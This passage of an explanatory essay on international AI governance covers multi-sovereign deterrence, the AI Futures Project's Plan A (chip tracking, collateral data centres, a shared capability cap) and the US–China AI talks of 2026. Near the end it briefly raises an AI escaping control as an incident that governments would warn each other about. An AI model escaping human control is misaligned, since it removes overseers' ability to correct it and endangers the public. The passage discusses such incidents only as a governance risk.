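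Multi-sovereign deterrence would spread power more widely. It builds on the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but adds an international body. This body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure sites and coordinate the work there. Every member state could monitor the work and stop it, at first through shared off switches and, in an extreme case, by acting alone. Neither the body nor a state that captured it could become a tyrant as long as the members kept the ability to stop its work.

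Supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence hope that Britain, France and the European Union could start such a coalition and press the two leaders to join. But this would bring back the two-key problem, because any state able to stop a dangerous project could also stop a harmless one to get its way.

### How Plan A would work

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Plan A describes what the group thinks governments should do, whereas the group's earlier scenarios, which ended with Consensus-1, described what it expected to happen. In the new scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

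Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of the plan, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still rely on it. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make. They would then trace existing chips, and the plan estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. All the traced chips would go to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit. A state that hid the other 1.5% would have about one sixty-sixth of the computing power it had declared, and the plan estimates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

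Under one plan, AI companies would keep competing, but with a cap on how capable their models could be. The United States and China would raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount until AIs matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then pause while those AIs worked on alignment under close guard. Companies would publish their research methods but not their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal at its most basic level, because neither country would have to worry that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

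Plan A uses data centres as collateral. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could quickly reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own centres before the other could capture them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. This arrangement is called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

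The collateral is essential because the plan allows far more chips to be built than exist now. Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder, because if the deal failed and they survived, the race would resume much faster. Someone who already expected an intelligence explosion to kill everyone would lose little by this. But someone who thought the risk was 10%, and that a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, might find that the plan had created the danger it was meant to avoid.

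A complete pause in AI development would avoid creating conditions that could easily lead to conflict. Plan A takes this option seriously but doubts that a treaty would last long enough. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades. Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI treaty in the same way. Plan A therefore recommends that governments use the time an agreement gains them to make progress on alignment.

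One commenter on *AI 2040* objects that openness could make matters worse, because someone might discover and publish a method for building superintelligence on ordinary computers, which would make counting chips useless. The commenter would restrict what researchers can publish and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. Neither the open plan nor the restricted one would work for long after such a discovery, so both depend on superintelligence continuing to need a lot of computing power.

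*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but barely explains how they would make decisions together. For example, if China thought the AIs were safe enough to raise the ceiling and America disagreed, the plan has no procedure for settling the dispute short of ending the deal.

| | Agreement of Scher and colleagues | Multi-sovereign deterrence | Plan A |
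|---|---|---|---|
| What it centralises | Limits on training and research, and the tracking of chips | Most advanced computing power | The chip supply, inspections and the ceiling on AI ability |
| What it leaves to states | The use of existing AI and all unrelated matters | The power to monitor and stop dangerous projects | Regulation of their own companies and, later, the values of their AIs |
| Who decides | At first, the United States and China | The joint body, though members can intervene | The United States and China together |
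| What happens to cheats | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Loss of computing power, then intervention by states | Destruction of their new data centres |

These arrangements would stop states from using superintelligence to win disputes over who owns an island or whether a minority may secede, but they would not settle those disputes. States would still have the ordinary means of war and diplomacy. Supporters of a dominant AI hope for much more than this, but their approach requires far more agreement about values.

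Plan A would eventually go further. Around 2040, once people were sure their AIs were fully aligned, governments would give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders would still control ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup. The AIs would then be limited enforcers in the full sense, and the same questions about their mistakes and who controls them would apply. However, several countries would have spent a decade testing the AIs before handing over any power.

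The six authors give something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

### What the United States and China did in 2026

Two months after the plan appeared, the two governments took a much smaller step. The mood before their September summit was poor, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). President Donald Trump argued that regulation might let China overtake America. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown that included China, but also wanted to keep limiting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

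The two countries nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI that month, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a direct channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

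On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but had no illusions about the countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific commitment, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a similar statement in 2024, but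 it covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

Such a rule could reduce the pressure to remove people from military decisions, since neither side would have to fear that the other had already done so. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the rule would work. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is in a sense involved, and a foreign inspector would have trouble telling that officer from one who thinks about each decision.

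In Fearon's terms, the talks deal mainly with secrecy and misunderstanding. A government that receives a warning about an escaped AI is less likely to mistake the damage for an attack. The two countries have announced no inspections, no joint control of chips and no penalty for cheating, so the commitment problem remains. Just before the Shenzhen summit, America tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said this competition would not affect the military agreement.

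China also wants a broader institution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The organisation would give poorer countries a say in AI policy and more access to the technology. China has also courted these countries with free open-source models. An organisation with many members could make an agreement between the two leading powers more acceptable to other countries, but the United States may see one based in Shanghai as a way for China to write the rules. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
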